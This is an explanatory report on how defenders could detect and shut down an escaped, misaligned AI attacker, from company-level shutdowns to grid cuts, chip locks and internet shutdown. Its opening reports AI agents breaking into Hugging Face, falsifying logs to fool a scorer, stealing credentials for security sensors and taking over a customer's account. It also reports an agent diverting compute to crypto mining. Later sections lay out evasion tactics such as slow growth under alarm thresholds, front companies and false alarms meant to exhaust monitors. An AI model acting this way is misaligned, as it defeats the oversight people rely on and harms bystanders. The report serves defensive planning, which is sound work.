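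The source therefore became known nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems, 23 days after the June alarm and about eight weeks after an OpenAI team first saw the forbidden behavior. Each company held half of the evidence, and a routine exchange of suspicious addresses and stolen credentials might have let them combine it sooner.

OpenAI has since expanded the automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning. It estimates, with hindsight, that the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The method works only on models whose operator is watching them, so OpenAI would not see the reasoning of a copy that had escaped to someone else's computers. The company also now expects on-call teams to pause any activity that sets off a severe alarm unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing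 a test causes little enough disruption to justify this rule, but larger shutdowns need stronger evidence.

The case also shows that defenders cannot assume their own logs are accurate. METR found that agents had falsified some recorded actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the falsifications it found were small trials, and where agents gave reasons, they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. On 19 July agents also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An alarm is safer if it uses records that the attacker cannot reach, such as electricity meter readings taken by another company.

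### Other recorded cases

Around the end of 2025, researchers working with Alibaba described a case that fits the resource-watching approach more closely. While they were training an agent called ROME, the company's cloud firewall reported a burst of forbidden traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining. The researchers suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the reports kept recurring, and when the researchers matched the times against their training records, they found that the agent had diverted computing capacity to mining, although nobody had asked it to. The firewall caught this without any theory of AI misbehavior, because mining traffic was not supposed to come from those machines.

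In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta each said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's disclosure covered break-ins at three organizations during misconfigured tests that went back to April. Some of these break-ins therefore were not public for up to three months, although Anthropic may have known about them before it disclosed them.

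The OpenAI agents also took over resources belonging to people who had no part in the tests. From 9 to 13 July they stored files in the account of a customer of an outside service, using login details already exposed online. OpenAI's security staff identified the account while investigating the agents' files. The activity may have looked to the service like a customer using an account.

Purchase records would have revealed almost none of this, because the agents in the Hugging Face case relied on accounts, machines and free public services that already existed. noze notes that their communications ran entirely through public services with good reputations, so a filter that blocks suspicious addresses would have let them pass. A defender who watches only for new resources will miss an attacker that takes over existing ones. Catching such an attacker requires the owners of accounts and machines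 to notice use that isn't theirs.

### An attacker that grows slowly

The agents at OpenAI were easy to notice because they overloaded a service and left thousands of messages where engineers could read them. One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. A more capable attacker could disguise itself as an ordinary customer, and might also trigger false alarms to wear out whoever is monitoring it.

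An alarm for abnormal growth would slow down even an attacker that avoids triggering it. Suppose an attacker starts with 10 accelerators and needs 10,000. If it doubles its holdings every month, it needs ten months. If defenders investigate anything that grows faster than 20 percent a month, an attacker staying just under that limit needs a little over three years. With a limit of 5 percent, it needs almost twelve years. But many honest AI companies have had months of growth above 20 percent, and the stricter the limit, the more of them investigators would have to clear.

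The attacker could get around the limit by splitting the growth among front companies. A hundred companies, each starting with 10 accelerators and growing at 5 percent a month, would together reach 10,000 in just under four years. Each would need a bank account, a registered address and probably a person to sign documents. If each had a 1 percent chance of exposure per year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would be exposed within four years is about 98 percent. Investigators would then have to trace the rest from that one.

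Waiting also carries risks for the attacker. Its developer may replace it with a newer model, a rival AI system may act first, and defenders may improve their methods. These pressures favor the defender only if the attacker needs many more resources than it already has. If it can carry out its attack with a small laboratory and a few copies of itself, it has no reason to acquire more, and the first sign of the attack may be a new genetic sequence in sewage.

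The hardest attacker to find this way is a misaligned model that its own developer is running at full scale. The developer bought the chips, pays for the electricity and authorized every copy, so every record would look normal.

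## Shutting down the computers

A misaligned model run by its own developer is hard to recognize but easy to find, because the developer knows which machines it is using. If the model copies itself elsewhere, stopping it also requires help from other companies and eventually other governments. A shutdown has to cover every machine the attacker has spread to, and a larger shutdown involves more people, takes longer and interrupts more ordinary work.

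### One model at one company

If a company decides that one of its models is acting against it, its engineers would stop the programs that run the model, block new ones from starting and lock the stored weights. They would also cancel the passwords and access keys that the model's agents hold, so that any copy they had missed could do less. They should do all this at once, since stopping the copies one at a time would warn the rest. They should keep a copy of the weights offline, because investigators will need it to work out what the model did.

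An engineer with the right access can stop a running program in seconds, and a company that had rehearsed could probably stop every copy it knew about within minutes. Finding out which programs to stop and deciding whether to stop them takes longer, and took OpenAI's responders about five and a half hours in the Hugging Face case. At this scale, only the engineer on call, someone in charge of security, and a manager who can accept the lost revenue have to act. If cloud companies sell access to the model from their own machines, each of them has to stop it too.

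Stopping one model leaves the company's other models running, and one of them may be an older version of the attacker with the same flaw. Staff may also hesitate to stop a model that the company relies on to write its software or watch its networks, unless a replacement is ready.

### One data center

Shutting down a whole site makes sense when nobody trusts the software that would stop a single model. Many cloud services automatically restart their work at another site when one fails, so staff have to disable that feature first. They then disconnect the outside cables and cut the power by hand. They also have to disconnect the batteries, which take over immediately when the mains supply is switched off, and the backup generators, which start soon afterwards.

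In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a MIRI catalog of measures for halting AI development, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) judge that shutting down an AI confined to data centers is relatively straightforward technically. A trained crew could probably shut down one building in minutes and a large campus in a few hours.

The staff at the site may never have dealt with the company whose model they have to stop, because many AI companies rent their computers. A phone call ordering a shutdown could be a hoax, and so could a later call ordering staff to switch everything back on. Codes that the two sides have exchanged in person would protect against both hoaxes. After the shutdown, the model's weights remain on the site's disks, and any copies of the model at other sites keep running. Every other customer of the data center also loses service.

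### One country

A government that wants to close all its AI data centers has to know where they are. Barnett and colleagues list measures that would let governments locate and control these data centers, and grade each measure by technological readiness. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" means no working prototype exists. The grades date from July 2025.

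| Measure | Use in a shutdown | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | Shows who bought the chips | High |
| Periodic inspections of data centers | Confirm that the chips are where the records place them | High |
| Controls at the data center, such as switches that disable chips | Stop the machines | High |
| Moving AI chips into a small number of declared data centers | Shortens the list of places to close | Medium |
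| Chips that report their own location | Reveal chips that someone has moved | Low |
| Chips that enforce limits on their own use | Stop machines that nobody can reach | Low |
| Monitoring or restricting consumer computers | Reaches copies outside data centers | Low |

Measures that depend on paperwork and visits are ready, but most of those that would work without the owner's cooperation are not. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking to start soon because delay will make it harder.

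With a complete register, the government could send the order to every owner at once, and most sites could shut down within a day. Checking that they had done so would take longer. If a country had 500 registered sites and 50 inspection teams, each able to check one site a day, the checks would take ten days. But if the 50 largest sites held 80 percent of the chips, the teams could check those first and confirm on the first day that most of the chips were off. The government would also need the legal power to give the order, and owners who had agreed beforehand to obey it.

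Undeclared sites would keep running. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that satellite images would easily reveal them. That is plausible for a site the size of a factory, but not for a few racks in a warehouse. Under the assumptions of the earlier energy budget, those racks could still run several copies. The order would also have no force abroad, even over the same company's machines.

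### A country that does not consent

Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect states to disable one another's AI projects, by force if necessary. A state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the system or loses it, so they have a reason to sabotage the project first. If every state knows this, none should try for a monopoly on superintelligence. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

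The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first read the developer's messages. Hackers or insiders could then covertly spoil the training of a model so that it performed poorly. Open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or a nearby power station would come next, followed by missile strikes. The final step would be an attack on many data centers at once, or threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

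Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state could not protect its project from these threats. No current defense protects above-ground data centers from hypersonic missiles. A data center deep underground could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

Only the more violent steps would shut down a system that was already running, since spoiling a training run does not affect a finished model. A missile strike could take less than a day once a government had chosen its targets, but choosing them might take months or years of espionage. A strike would also leave the attacker's copies in other countries untouched, and it might start a war between governments that needed to work together against the attacker.

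MAIM also depends on governments interpreting one another's actions correctly. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI could generate elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions, and a misaligned system could use the same methods to persuade one government that another was about to strike. To reduce these risks, they want states to agree on what each step of escalation means, build data centers far from cities and accept inspections. They also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states disable a project together without attacking it.

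### Most of the world's AI chips

In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes a way to build a joint off-switch into the hardware. He would first try making people legally liable for the damage their AI systems do. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to reduce its available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. This "soft pause" would give people time to prepare, and he thinks a year of work at wartime intensity could be worth a hundred years of complacency.

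Every new industrial AI chip would come with a small trusted component that controls whether it may run. Once a week the component would require digital signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would be the same for every device, so the three bodies could not renew one customer's chips without renewing everyone's. They would start a pause by withholding their signatures.

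Because a missing signature stops the chips, an attacker could not keep them running by cutting communications. It would have to steal or forge all three signatures, or defeat the trusted component itself. But any one of the three bodies could stop the world's AI chips by refusing to sign, and so could anyone who coerced it. The chips could also stop by accident. If each body independently failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, this would happen about once every six years. Requiring only two signatures would make accidental stops much rarer, but an attacker would then need to capture only two bodies to keep its chips running.

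If the decision to pause came at a random time in the week, the chips would run for another three and a half days on average. That is slow against an attacker that can copy itself in hours. Daily signatures would reduce the average to 12 hours, but would give the bodies seven times as many chances to fail.

The chips already in use have no such component. Barnett and colleagues cite a forecast that the world's AI compute would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip had the lock from the start of those two years, about 90 percent of all compute would have it by the end, and 99 percent after four years at the same pace. The soft pause would therefore need at least two years of preparation to make even the smallest cut Buterin has in mind.

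Hendrycks and colleagues propose a similar lock and think it could be added by updating a chip's firmware, its basic software, without a new design. They compare the lock to the feature that lets owners remotely disable a stolen iPhone. They want to make smuggled chips less useful and do not claim that the lock would be perfectly secure. It would need to be much stronger to withstand a superintelligent attacker, which may partly explain why Barnett and colleagues give hardware controls their lowest grade.

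### Why Buterin prefers a switch to a ban

The soft pause places little burden on developers until someone uses it. Buterin also prefers it to rules based on how much a model costs to train. He thinks such rules go out of date quickly, whereas available compute has mattered through several generations of AI. He would exempt laptops, and he expects the nuisance of a weekly online check to discourage governments from extending the scheme to them.

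His strongest argument is that exemptions are difficult when signatures work for every chip or for none. When a law orders a shutdown, officials can excuse particular users, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules. He thinks a disaster would most likely start with a military. He also rejects plans in which one country wins the AI race and then limits the others, and would rather limit everyone equally.

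In December 2025, after US Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building data centers, Buterin compared that proposal with the switch. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025) reports that he considered the ability to cut 90 to 99 percent of compute at a critical moment more effective than slowing down now. He also wanted policy to distinguish the largest data centers from small, decentralized systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *Vitalik Buterin pushes back on Bernie Sanders call to pause AI*.

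A construction ban leaves every existing chip running, so it cannot interrupt an attack. But it limits how much compute an attacker could find, and it requires no new hardware or secret keys. Barnett and colleagues describe a related plan, a worldwide moratorium on producing new AI chips. A few dozen advanced factories make these chips, and rival states could check for themselves whether the factories were operating. Governments could start with such a moratorium while engineers developed the locks, but a long halt would also delay locked chips.

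### How long a cut lasts

A cut in compute loses its effect over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. If a fraction r of the compute remains and algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the remaining chips can do what the full stock could do on the day of the cut after

t = log(1/r) ÷ log g years.

For a 99 percent cut, r is 0.01. If efficiency triples every year, t = log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years.

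| Efficiency gain per year | A 90% cut lasts | A 99% cut lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Cutting compute by 99 percent instead of 90 percent only doubles the time before better algorithms make up for the loss. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) takes the threefold yearly rate of improvement from earlier research, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from 38 benchmarks on one scale and compares them with training compute. Its central estimate is a sixfold gain per year, but that depends heavily on which family of models is used to judge the value of extra compute, and its estimates range from no gain to 50-fold. At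 50-fold, algorithms would make up for even a 99 percent cut in about 14 months.

At the sixfold rate, a 90 percent soft pause would lose its effect after 1.3 years, before a two-year pause ended. New chips would shorten the time further. If production continued without locks and compute grew tenfold every two years, then at the threefold rate for algorithms the effect of a 99 percent cut would last about two years instead of 4.2. A long pause therefore has to cover new chips as well as old ones. Ending it is also risky, because developers would get all their hardware back at once. After two years at the threefold rate, the same chips would be nine times as effective for training as before the pause.

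The calculation applies only to the training of new models. An attacker that already exists can act without any further training.

### Whether the cut would also slow research

The table assumes that research continues at its old pace, but researchers need compute for their experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023 came from adopting the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing a model's size with the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at large scale, so much of the apparent progress in algorithms may come from the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that better data may explain most of the gains. If these accounts are right, a deep cut in compute could slow progress considerably.

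Barnett found a reason for doubt when he catalogued 36 innovations used in two openly available models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the original experiments. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations with no more than eight of NVIDIA's H100 chips. He counted only published experiments, so the true amount of compute was higher, but researchers who were short of chips would also have wasted less. The requirements are also growing, and he projects that by 2028 the typical innovation might take the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s.

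The two findings are compatible, because a small team may need little compute to discover an idea that becomes valuable only when a large company uses it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly found that some innovations raised efficiency by up to 3.5 times without needing much hardware, but that the most important ones depended on large amounts of compute.

If the cut halved the pace of research, each doubling of efficiency would take twice as long, and every figure in the table would double. A 99 percent cut at the threefold rate would then last 8.4 years. Governments could try to slow research further by banning some of it, a measure to which Barnett and colleagues give a medium grade. A ban would be hard to enforce against small teams and would not affect an attacker doing its own research.

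Such an attacker would have fewer researchers as well as fewer chips for experiments, since its researchers are copies of itself. How much further the loss of experiments would set it back depends on whether extra thinking can replace them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied this question using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but the two versions of their economic model gave conflicting answers.

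### What a cut would miss

None of the measures above for stopping machines can reach an attacker that has spread to personal computers. In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues recommend first finding out which hardware the attacker is running on, for example by tracing its internet addresses. They warn that this could be effectively impossible once many copies are running on home machines or on a botnet, a network of secretly hijacked computers. Strict identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job platforms would make it harder for the attacker to spread, and so would public campaigns asking people not to help it.

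If those steps fail, the appendix suggests research into last resorts: switching off parts of the electricity grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or using cyber weapons against the infected machines. It is unclear whether any of these would work, and all of them would damage equipment or services defenders also need.

Home computers are individually weak, but there are a great many of them. An attacker who controlled a million, each with a graphics card a tenth as fast as a data center accelerator, would have the equivalent of 100,000 accelerators, enough to run 12,500 copies under the energy budget's assumptions. The real number would be much lower, because home internet connections are far too slow to link the cards as a data center does. But if one copy could fit on a single card, the slow connections would matter little. Buterin expects that a laptop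 will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today, so he regards the soft pause as a temporary measure.

Openly released models make shutdown harder, because anyone can download the weights and nobody can recall them. If the attacker is such a model, or a modified version of one, no company can switch off every copy. If it is a closed model that has lost most of its chips, it might use open models on other people's machines to continue some of its work. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting future releases. Another measure they list is making models that run only on particular hardware, so that a stolen copy would be useless elsewhere, but no working prototype existed when they wrote.

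Hospitals, banks and power companies may come to rely on AI for daily work and would then press for exemptions from any shutdown. Barnett and colleagues consider letting some verified uses continue, whereas Buterin's signature scheme would stop every industrial chip that carried the lock. If governments exempted 5 percent of compute for essential services, a cut could reach at most 95 percent, which at the threefold rate would last 2.7 years instead of 4.2. An attacker would also have a strong reason to hide among the exempted machines.

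## Cutting electricity and networks

If an attacker has copied itself onto other people's machines, grid operators and network companies can still cut off those machines' electricity and communications without the owners' help. A wider cut requires less knowledge of where the attacker is, but it takes power or communications from more uninvolved people.

### Disconnecting one large customer

A large data center usually has its own high-voltage connection, so a utility can switch it off without cutting power to nearby homes. American lawmakers and regulators spent much of 2025 and 2026 writing rules for such shutoffs, though not with AI attackers in mind. Demand from data centers was growing so fast that grid operators wanted to be able to disconnect them when electricity ran short.

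Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, covers new customers that draw 75 megawatts or more, enough to run about 6,000 copies of an attacker under the earlier energy budget. A House version of the bill requires utilities to have cut-off equipment in place before a new customer connects to the high-voltage network. The law firm Perkins Coie writes that remote curtailment, or ordering a cut in a distant customer's power use, is "no longer theoretical".

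White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes the first test of the law's rules for data centers that share a connection with a power plant. The applicants, in partnership with Google, planned a 260-megawatt AI data center beside an existing wind farm. Another data center on the same connection already had to disconnect in emergencies, and the applicants argued that requiring theirs to do so too would count the wind farm's output twice. In July 2026 the state's Public Utility Commission disagreed, because a data center that stayed on would use the wind power before it reached the grid. Both sites must now be able to disconnect within 30 minutes of an instruction, which would remove 525.5 megawatts of demand in total.

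One of the companies also warned that such a fast shutdown could break servers and destroy data. The Texas commission rejected this argument, replying that developers had accepted the risk in return for a quicker connection. A government disconnecting data centers during an attack would hear the same objection.

Half an hour is quick for a winter storm but slow for an attack, since a one-terabyte model can be copied out over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 13 minutes. Under the Texas order, ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, is even supposed to give an hour's warning "when practicable". Defenders would therefore have to cut a site's network cables before its power or at the same time, and they would need legal authority to act in an emergency unrelated to weather.

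Grid operators elsewhere have less power to single out data centers. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and on the East Coast, wanted to curtail power to large customers that had not arranged new generation to match their demand. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). According to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*, PJM cannot cut off new data centers before homes and hospitals, and state officials decide who loses power first.

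The regional grid operator PJM got a registry of sites that use large amounts of electricity, which could help defenders find an attacker's larger hosts. PJM must also offer services for data centers that sit beside power plants and agree to limit what they draw from the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). Those limits bind only the customers that choose these services. By December 2026 six regional operators had proposed rules for large customers, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) notes that the proposals differ on curtailment. A national order to disconnect data centers would therefore follow a different procedure in each region.

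### Generators and private power stations

Cutting the grid connection does not stop a data center that makes its own electricity, and Texas regulators wrote their rules on the assumption that large customers may be able to do so. Under the draft rules summarized in Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections*, large customers had to disclose backup generation that could meet at least half their demand. In an energy emergency, ERCOT could direct them to run it or use less power. The commission adopted softened standards in September 2026, DiGangi reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026).

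When a grid is short of power, a customer can help equally by starting its own generators or switching off its machines. Only switching off the machines helps against an AI attacker, because generators would keep them running. Disclosing which sites have generators is still useful, because defenders would know beforehand which generators they must also stop.

Fuel limits how long backup generators can run. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a liter per kilowatt-hour, so a site drawing 100 megawatts would burn about 25,000 liters an hour. It would need a tanker truck about every hour and a half, and police could stop the trucks. But an attacker could stretch the fuel by running fewer copies. Two days' fuel for 100 megawatts would supply one megawatt, enough for about 83 copies, for 200 days. The actual time would be shorter, because large engines run badly at a small fraction of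 their capacity and somebody has to maintain them. Sending a crew to stop the generators by hand is more reliable than waiting for the fuel to run out.

A gas-fired power station with its own pipeline doesn't need trucks to deliver fuel. The Texas site with the wind farm also has 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines under construction, according to White & Case, enough to run about 78,000 copies. An order to disconnect from the grid would not shut them down. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT has said "truly islanded" facilities, which have no grid connection, would generally fall outside its connection process, though they might have to register with the state commission. To stop such a site, defenders would have to persuade the pipeline company to close a valve, or send people to shut down the turbines.

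The new rules may make this problem worse. White & Case suggest that the risk of 30-minute shutdowns could encourage developers to build long-lasting energy storage and fully separate power systems, which the grid operator cannot cut. To keep the option of disconnection, a government could require an accessible manual shut-off on private supplies too, before the site opens.

### Darkening a region or a whole grid

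If the attacker is running on thousands of small machines in one area, disconnecting large electricity customers will not stop it. Utilities can also shed load, which means switching off whole districts to reduce demand. In an ordinary shortage they rotate the cuts so that nobody is without power for long. Rotation would do little against an attacker. If a quarter of the districts were dark at any moment, the attacker would lose about a quarter of its computing in the region, and each stopped copy could restart from its disk when power returned. A continuous cut would stop desktop computers at once and laptops within hours, but copies outside the region would keep running.

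Disconnecting many data centers at once is dangerous for the grid. Generation must match demand from second to second, and if much of the demand vanishes, power stations may disconnect to avoid damage. Texas regulators voted 5–0 in July 2026 to require data centers to stay online through brief disturbances. E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports that experts worry sudden drop-offs could spread to other facilities and generators. Defenders could disconnect sites in stages while power stations reduced their output, but an attacker at the last sites to be disconnected would have more time to react.

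Blacking out an entire grid doesn't require knowing where the attacker is within it. A blackout stops every machine except those powered by the same generators and private power stations, or by solar panels with batteries. A copy that draws 12 kilowatts would need the output of about a dozen home solar systems that each yield 25 kilowatt-hours a day. A more efficient copy that fits on one accelerator would need only about one and a half.

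Operators would then have to restart the grid. Most power stations need electricity from outside to start, so operators begin with the few that can start alone and connect the rest to them piece by piece. An attacker that controls the operators' software could interfere with this, which is another reason for the hand-operated equipment that Gruetzemacher wants. Restoring the grid would also restore power to the infected machines. A blackout gives defenders time to find the attacker, but they would have to search with little power and poor communications.

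### Three options with global reach

Cutting power country by country may take too long if the attacker has already spread around the world. The RAND assessment *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three measures that could have worldwide effects and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. Vermeer assumed that the attacker had spread globally, or soon would, and that the threat was so imminent and catastrophic that defenders might accept enormous damage to stop it. He told Vox that people often propose such "wild options" without asking whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026).

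### A nuclear electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead exploded high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse. The first part of the pulse is very brief and creates high voltages in conductors, including wires and circuit boards. This part interested Vermeer most, because it might destroy the computers that the attacker runs on. A slower part acts on long power lines and could cause catastrophic damage to the grid.

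At its strongest, the pulse would produce about 500 volts in a wire one centimeter long, which could ruin small components connected to it. A building with metal walls and no windows would reduce that to about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry protect less, but still significantly. Many electronic devices have some protection against static electricity, which also helps against the pulse. Vermeer thinks large computing facilities, the most likely targets, may be especially well shielded. Nobody can find out how well the method would work without setting off a real pulse.

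The pulse from one explosion could affect more than a million square kilometers, but its field would exceed three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land, or 15 million square kilometers, would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time, because each one changes the atmosphere in a way that weakens the next, and he could not say how long the gaps would need to be.

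Vermeer warns that the launches would look "exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike" to other nuclear powers, which might respond with their own weapons before learning why the missiles were launched. An explanation in advance might help, if those powers believed it and the attacker had not taught them to distrust such messages.

Even without retaliation, the pulse would have to hurt the attacker more than it hurt the people fighting it. Vermeer points out that shielded robots might be largely unaffected and that the attacker could restore itself from backups, whereas people would have lost much of the equipment they needed to respond. Long cables collect more of the pulse than short ones, so an unplugged disk in a drawer would be one of the things most likely to survive.

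Vermeer doubts that all these conditions could hold at once, especially for a worldwide attack. The method is easier to imagine against a few known places, such as one country's data centers. But defenders who know where the attacker is have less drastic options. Vermeer suggests that authorities might instead cut the power to a cluster of data centers or to a region.

### Shutting down the internet

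The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, and a worldwide shutdown would have to interrupt the traffic between them. Vermeer considered interfering with routing, the domain name system and the physical places where networks meet.

To route traffic between networks, each network announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and they pass the information on. A small group of backbone companies connects everyone else. If all of them withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But no official list of these companies exists, most of them are probably outside the United States, and their monitoring systems might automatically reverse the change. Even if every company cooperated, an attacker that controlled machines in many smaller networks might set up its own routes between those networks. Vermeer considers this one of the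 weakest points of the plan.

The domain name system translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. It relies on 13 root servers, which 12 organizations operate through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organizations are based in the United States and the other three in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government would have fewer parties to persuade than with routing. But if the root servers were shut down, most lookups would keep working for about a day, because other servers keep their own copies of the information. An attacker could also store the numerical addresses it needed and avoid lookups altogether.

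Networks also need physical connections. Many of them meet at internet exchange points, buildings where companies connect their equipment to pass traffic to each other, and there are more than 1,000 of these. Submarine cables reportedly carry over 99 percent of traffic between continents, and more than 600 are active or planned. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of almost every government. Satellites would still work, and so would the private links that large companies have built between their own facilities, so Vermeer judges a complete physical shutdown to be impossible in the time available.

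An incomplete shutdown would still make it much harder for the attacker to spread. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the only surviving route carried one megabit per second, copying it would take about three months. Short messages between copies would still get through, as they would from a shielded data center with a small leak.

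None of the three methods removes the attacker from any machine. Copies inside a data center can keep working together over its internal cables, and isolated copies can follow a plan they agreed on before the cut. The defenders would have to find and delete the copies by other means, and organize that work without the internet. Whether the shutdown favored people or the attacker would depend largely on which side had prepared to work without a network.

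### Sending other AI systems after the attacker

Vermeer thinks specialized AI tools may be more likely to work than the other two options, but he calls them highly speculative. These would be narrow systems with little or no freedom to pursue their own goals, and defenders would release them after the attacker appeared.

His colleague Edward Geist suggested one kind, called digital vermin. These programs would copy themselves onto the machines the attacker was using and waste computing power on useless calculations. To survive, they would have to change themselves faster than the attacker learned to delete them. Designers would want a way to switch them off afterwards, but the attacker might discover the switch and use it first. Vermeer is willing to do without the switch if the emergency is bad enough, though people would then have to remove the programs some other way.

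A hunter/killer AI would search infected systems and remove the attacker. It would need skills close to the attacker's while remaining under human control, and Vermeer suspects no system could do both. Restrictions tight enough to keep the hunter under control might make it too weak to win. The hunter would have one advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centers to run on, while the attacker would have to steal capacity from scattered devices.

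OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate. Engineers would have to release a hunter AI with similar skills onto the open internet, under time pressure and against an opponent trying to subvert it. A hunter built from the same model as the attacker might also share the flaw that made the attacker dangerous.

Other emergency measures would also interfere with the hunter. A worldwide cut in compute, such as Buterin's soft pause, would remove its computing advantage by stopping its chips along with everyone else's, and an internet shutdown would keep it from reaching infected machines. Vermeer accounts for the second conflict by suggesting that defenders release the tools first, then shut down the internet to stop surviving copies from spreading, and use the nuclear pulse only as a last resort. To use a hunter during a compute pause, defenders would need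 to exempt some chips beforehand, and those chips would become a target for the attacker.

### Local measures prepared in advance

Vermeer draws three conclusions from the three options. First, existing technical tools may not stop an AI that has spread worldwide. Second, coordination and planning before a crisis matter a great deal because they would make fast local, regional and national responses possible. One country acting alone at the last moment would do great damage with little chance of success. Third, prevention is all the more important because good remedies are lacking.

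His first conclusion covers only a sample of the possible measures. He deliberately left out local power cuts, network segmentation, and efforts to deter or persuade the attacker, although he thinks these are probably essential to a complete strategy. He also left out missile strikes and high-powered microwave weapons, because they would be hard to extend to the whole world. The planned local responses in his second conclusion would rely heavily on the kinds of measures he did not assess.

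Network segmentation means dividing a network into parts and controlling or cutting the links between them, so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. A power company might separate the computers that run its substations from those that handle its email. In an emergency it could cut the link and keep the substations working, but only if they were designed to work without the rest of the network. A company that tries this for the first time during an attack may find that its control room depends on a password server on the email side of the link.

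Segmentation also helps defenders remove the attacker, which Vermeer's internet shutdown does not do by itself. On an open network, an attacker can reinfect a cleaned machine from its neighbor within minutes. If defenders divide the network into 20 isolated parts and clean one part a day, they finish in 20 days, provided that nothing crosses the boundaries. Erasing each machine and reinstalling its software from a trusted offline copy is better than searching for the attacker, since a capable attacker may be able to hide.

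Power companies could help by restoring electricity in the same order. After a blackout they have to reconnect the grid in pieces anyway, so inspectors could check the data centers in each district before its power returned. Inspectors could not check every home computer, though, and a single missed copy with a working connection might restart the spread.

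## What a shutdown does to people, and how to reduce it

Defenders who keep electricity and networks off while they look for missed copies also hurt the people they are trying to protect, and the harm grows with each day of searching. The harm also depends on what they switch off. Few people would die if AI services stopped tomorrow, but a year without electricity worldwide could cause famine.

### Losing AI services

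No country has lost all its AI services at once, so nobody has measured the harm this would do. It is probably still modest, though rising. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of firms reported using AI agents at least moderately. Deloitte surveyed only firms that already use AI, so the share among all firms is probably lower.

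The harm from a shutdown depends heavily on whether the people who used to do the work are still there. If an AI assistant helps 100 insurance clerks handle 25 percent more claims, losing it cuts the company's output by a fifth. If the company later has 20 clerks and an AI doing what 100 clerks once did, losing the AI cuts output by about four fifths, and the company cannot rehire 80 experienced people in a week. The harm can therefore rise sharply as AI replaces staff, even if the amount of work done stays the same.

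Security vendors interviewed in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* expect small companies to be the most exposed, because these companies are likely to depend on the same few models. The vendors advise firms to list every process that relies on a model and to avoid depending on one provider. A second provider helps when one company's model fails, but if a government switches off every large model, the only fallback is staff who still know how to do the work.

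### Losing computers or the internet

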